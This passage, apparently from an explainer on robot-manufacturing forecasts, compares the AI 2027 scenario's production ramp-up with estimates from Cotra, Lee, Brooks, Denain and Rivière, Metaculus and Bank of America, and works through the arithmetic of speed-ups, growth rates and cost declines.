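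Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, gives two replies. She argues that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. The first reply is stronger for chip plants than for the thousands of small suppliers that a robot industry depends on, since automating each supplier is less profitable. The second applies more widely, but every failed experiment uses up materials and machine time. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligence has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions.

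Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from videos, thinks people underestimate how hard it is to get a technology to work at scale. He argues that this is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that supply chains, deployment and customer support don't follow automatically. Much of that work is organisation, which AI might do very well. The rest is repairs and replacements at thousands of sites, which AI would need people or working robots to carry out.

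### Designing around the slow steps

The best reply to the 1.8 figure is that a superintelligence wouldn't have to build today's robots in today's factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to design robots that are better and cheaper to make. Those robots would then help build more efficient factories for still better robots. If precision grinding is slow, the superintelligence could choose joints that don't need it. Some engineers have already put large motors with simple gears in robots' legs. Lee argues similarly in Asterisk that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

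In the 20-month example, the ten months of slow steps would have to shrink to three for the whole project to go five times as fast:

20 ÷ (1 + 3) = 5

A redesign that removed only half of the slow time would still raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3, so redesign could matter more than doing the existing steps faster.

But a new design has to go through testing again, and its parts may need machines that nobody has built yet. AI could simulate a new joint quickly, but it would still have to test how the real joint wears. Redesign would therefore probably help more in the second and third years than in the first, when manufacturers could start at once with parts that suppliers already make.

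### Forecasts with human managers

Denain and Rivière leave superintelligence out of their forecast. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, that robots don't yet build robots, and that demand jumps hugely at the end of 2027. They forecast the annual production rate three years later, at the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard |
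|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

For humanoids, reaching the middle range would require reducer makers to expand aggressively and several waves of factories to open on time. Going above 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably have to be simple ones without dexterous hands. Four-legged robots need fewer small precision reducers and start from a larger base. Drone output could rise within the first year, without waiting for new factories.

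The lower humanoid range is quite cautious, since it requires output to grow 2- to 2.5-fold a year from 200,000, slower than fighter production grew. The middle range requires growth of 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, at or above the fighter rate.

These ranges already allow for factories and reducers, so they give another way to calculate the speed-up *AI 2027* needs. To reach 12 million in one year, output would have to grow 3.1 to 3.8 times as fast as in the middle range, and 4.5 to 6.1 times as fast as in the lower range. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to shorten their timeline after the first few waves of production, but don't estimate by how much.

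### Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Lee disagree in Asterisk about how soon AI will be "self-sufficient", with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Neither forecasts a production rate, and Cotra's forecast includes the possibility that AI gets there without ordinary robots, by developing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

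Lee separately estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype robot with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Even this range implies fast growth. Starting from 10,000 adequate robots, the number would have to double every 7 to 18 months, which is similar to the growth of wartime production and of China's electric-car industry. Growth five times as fast would shorten his 10 to 20 years to two to four.

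Lee is much more sceptical about when the count would start. He doesn't think any current humanoid qualifies, because their hands are too crude and they cost too much to repair. A robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying, however many the factory could make. Cotra and Binder both lean towards thinking poor control is the bigger problem.

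She asked whether Lee would extrapolate if production of robots with adequate bodies were doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they begin, but said reliability isn't. He said that software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

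Lee and Cotra both say they would watch the number of humanoids over the next two or three years. Lee would also watch what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in numbers would make him think he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". The near-quadrupling of shipments in the first half of 2026 is evidence against his view, but weaker evidence than he had in mind, because so many of the robots went to entertainment and research, where a breakdown every few days may not matter much. Cotra wants to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving and a survey of how many people each step of AI production still needs.

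### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus released a series of robotics questions alongside Denain and Rivière's report. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists the following estimates as of October 2026.

| Question | Current estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |
| Chinese makers' share of precision-reducer shipments by the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |
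| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |

Some of these questions bear on the assumptions behind a fast ramp-up, although none is about how many humanoids factories will make. Assembling a computer is much easier than assembling a robot, so if robots can't assemble computers until 2030, people would have to do most of the fine assembly in a 2028 boom. The $500 billion project would be something like the demand shock that Denain and Rivière assume, although it could start as late as 2030. The equipment to make strain-wave gears for 12 million humanoids a year might cost only about 1.5% of that sum.

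Only 11 to 32 people answered each question, so a few new forecasters can change the result. In June 2026, when 19 people had answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the estimate was August 2030. It moved six months earlier within about four months. The forecasts also aren't fully independent of Denain and Rivière's work. One key factor listed for Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000*, which stands at 40%, is that output of four-legged robots is doubling every ten months, which matches their estimate.

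Metaculus' older question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) asks about total sales of humanoids for household tasks, rather than annual output. In October 2025, the estimate from 23 forecasters was 3.47 million before 2031.

### A bank's forecast

Bank of America expects annual humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Lichtenberg. The bank bases this on ageing workforces, labour shortages, rising wages and high staff turnover, which it thinks will make humanoids attractive before they fully match people. It doesn't assume superintelligence or a sudden jump in demand. Its forecast for all of 2030 is slightly more than factories produce in a single month in *AI 2027*.

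The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. Based on the bank's shipment figures, that cost would fall roughly 10% with each doubling of cumulative output, half the rate Todd uses.

In its longest-range forecast, the bank expects the stock of humanoids to reach 3 billion by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. If shipments grow steadily to 1.2 million in 2030, about 2.4 million humanoids will have shipped by then, and the stock would need to double roughly every three years from then until 2060. Lichtenberg notes the bank's warning that technology, regulation and economics could all be obstacles, and that no forecast can fully model them.

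The bank forecasts a total of 2.4 million humanoids of every kind by the end of 2030, but the Metaculus forecasters expected 3.47 million for housework alone, so the two forecasts can't both be right. Neither assumes that AI runs the factories. Lichtenberg describes the household humanoid as "a 2040s story".
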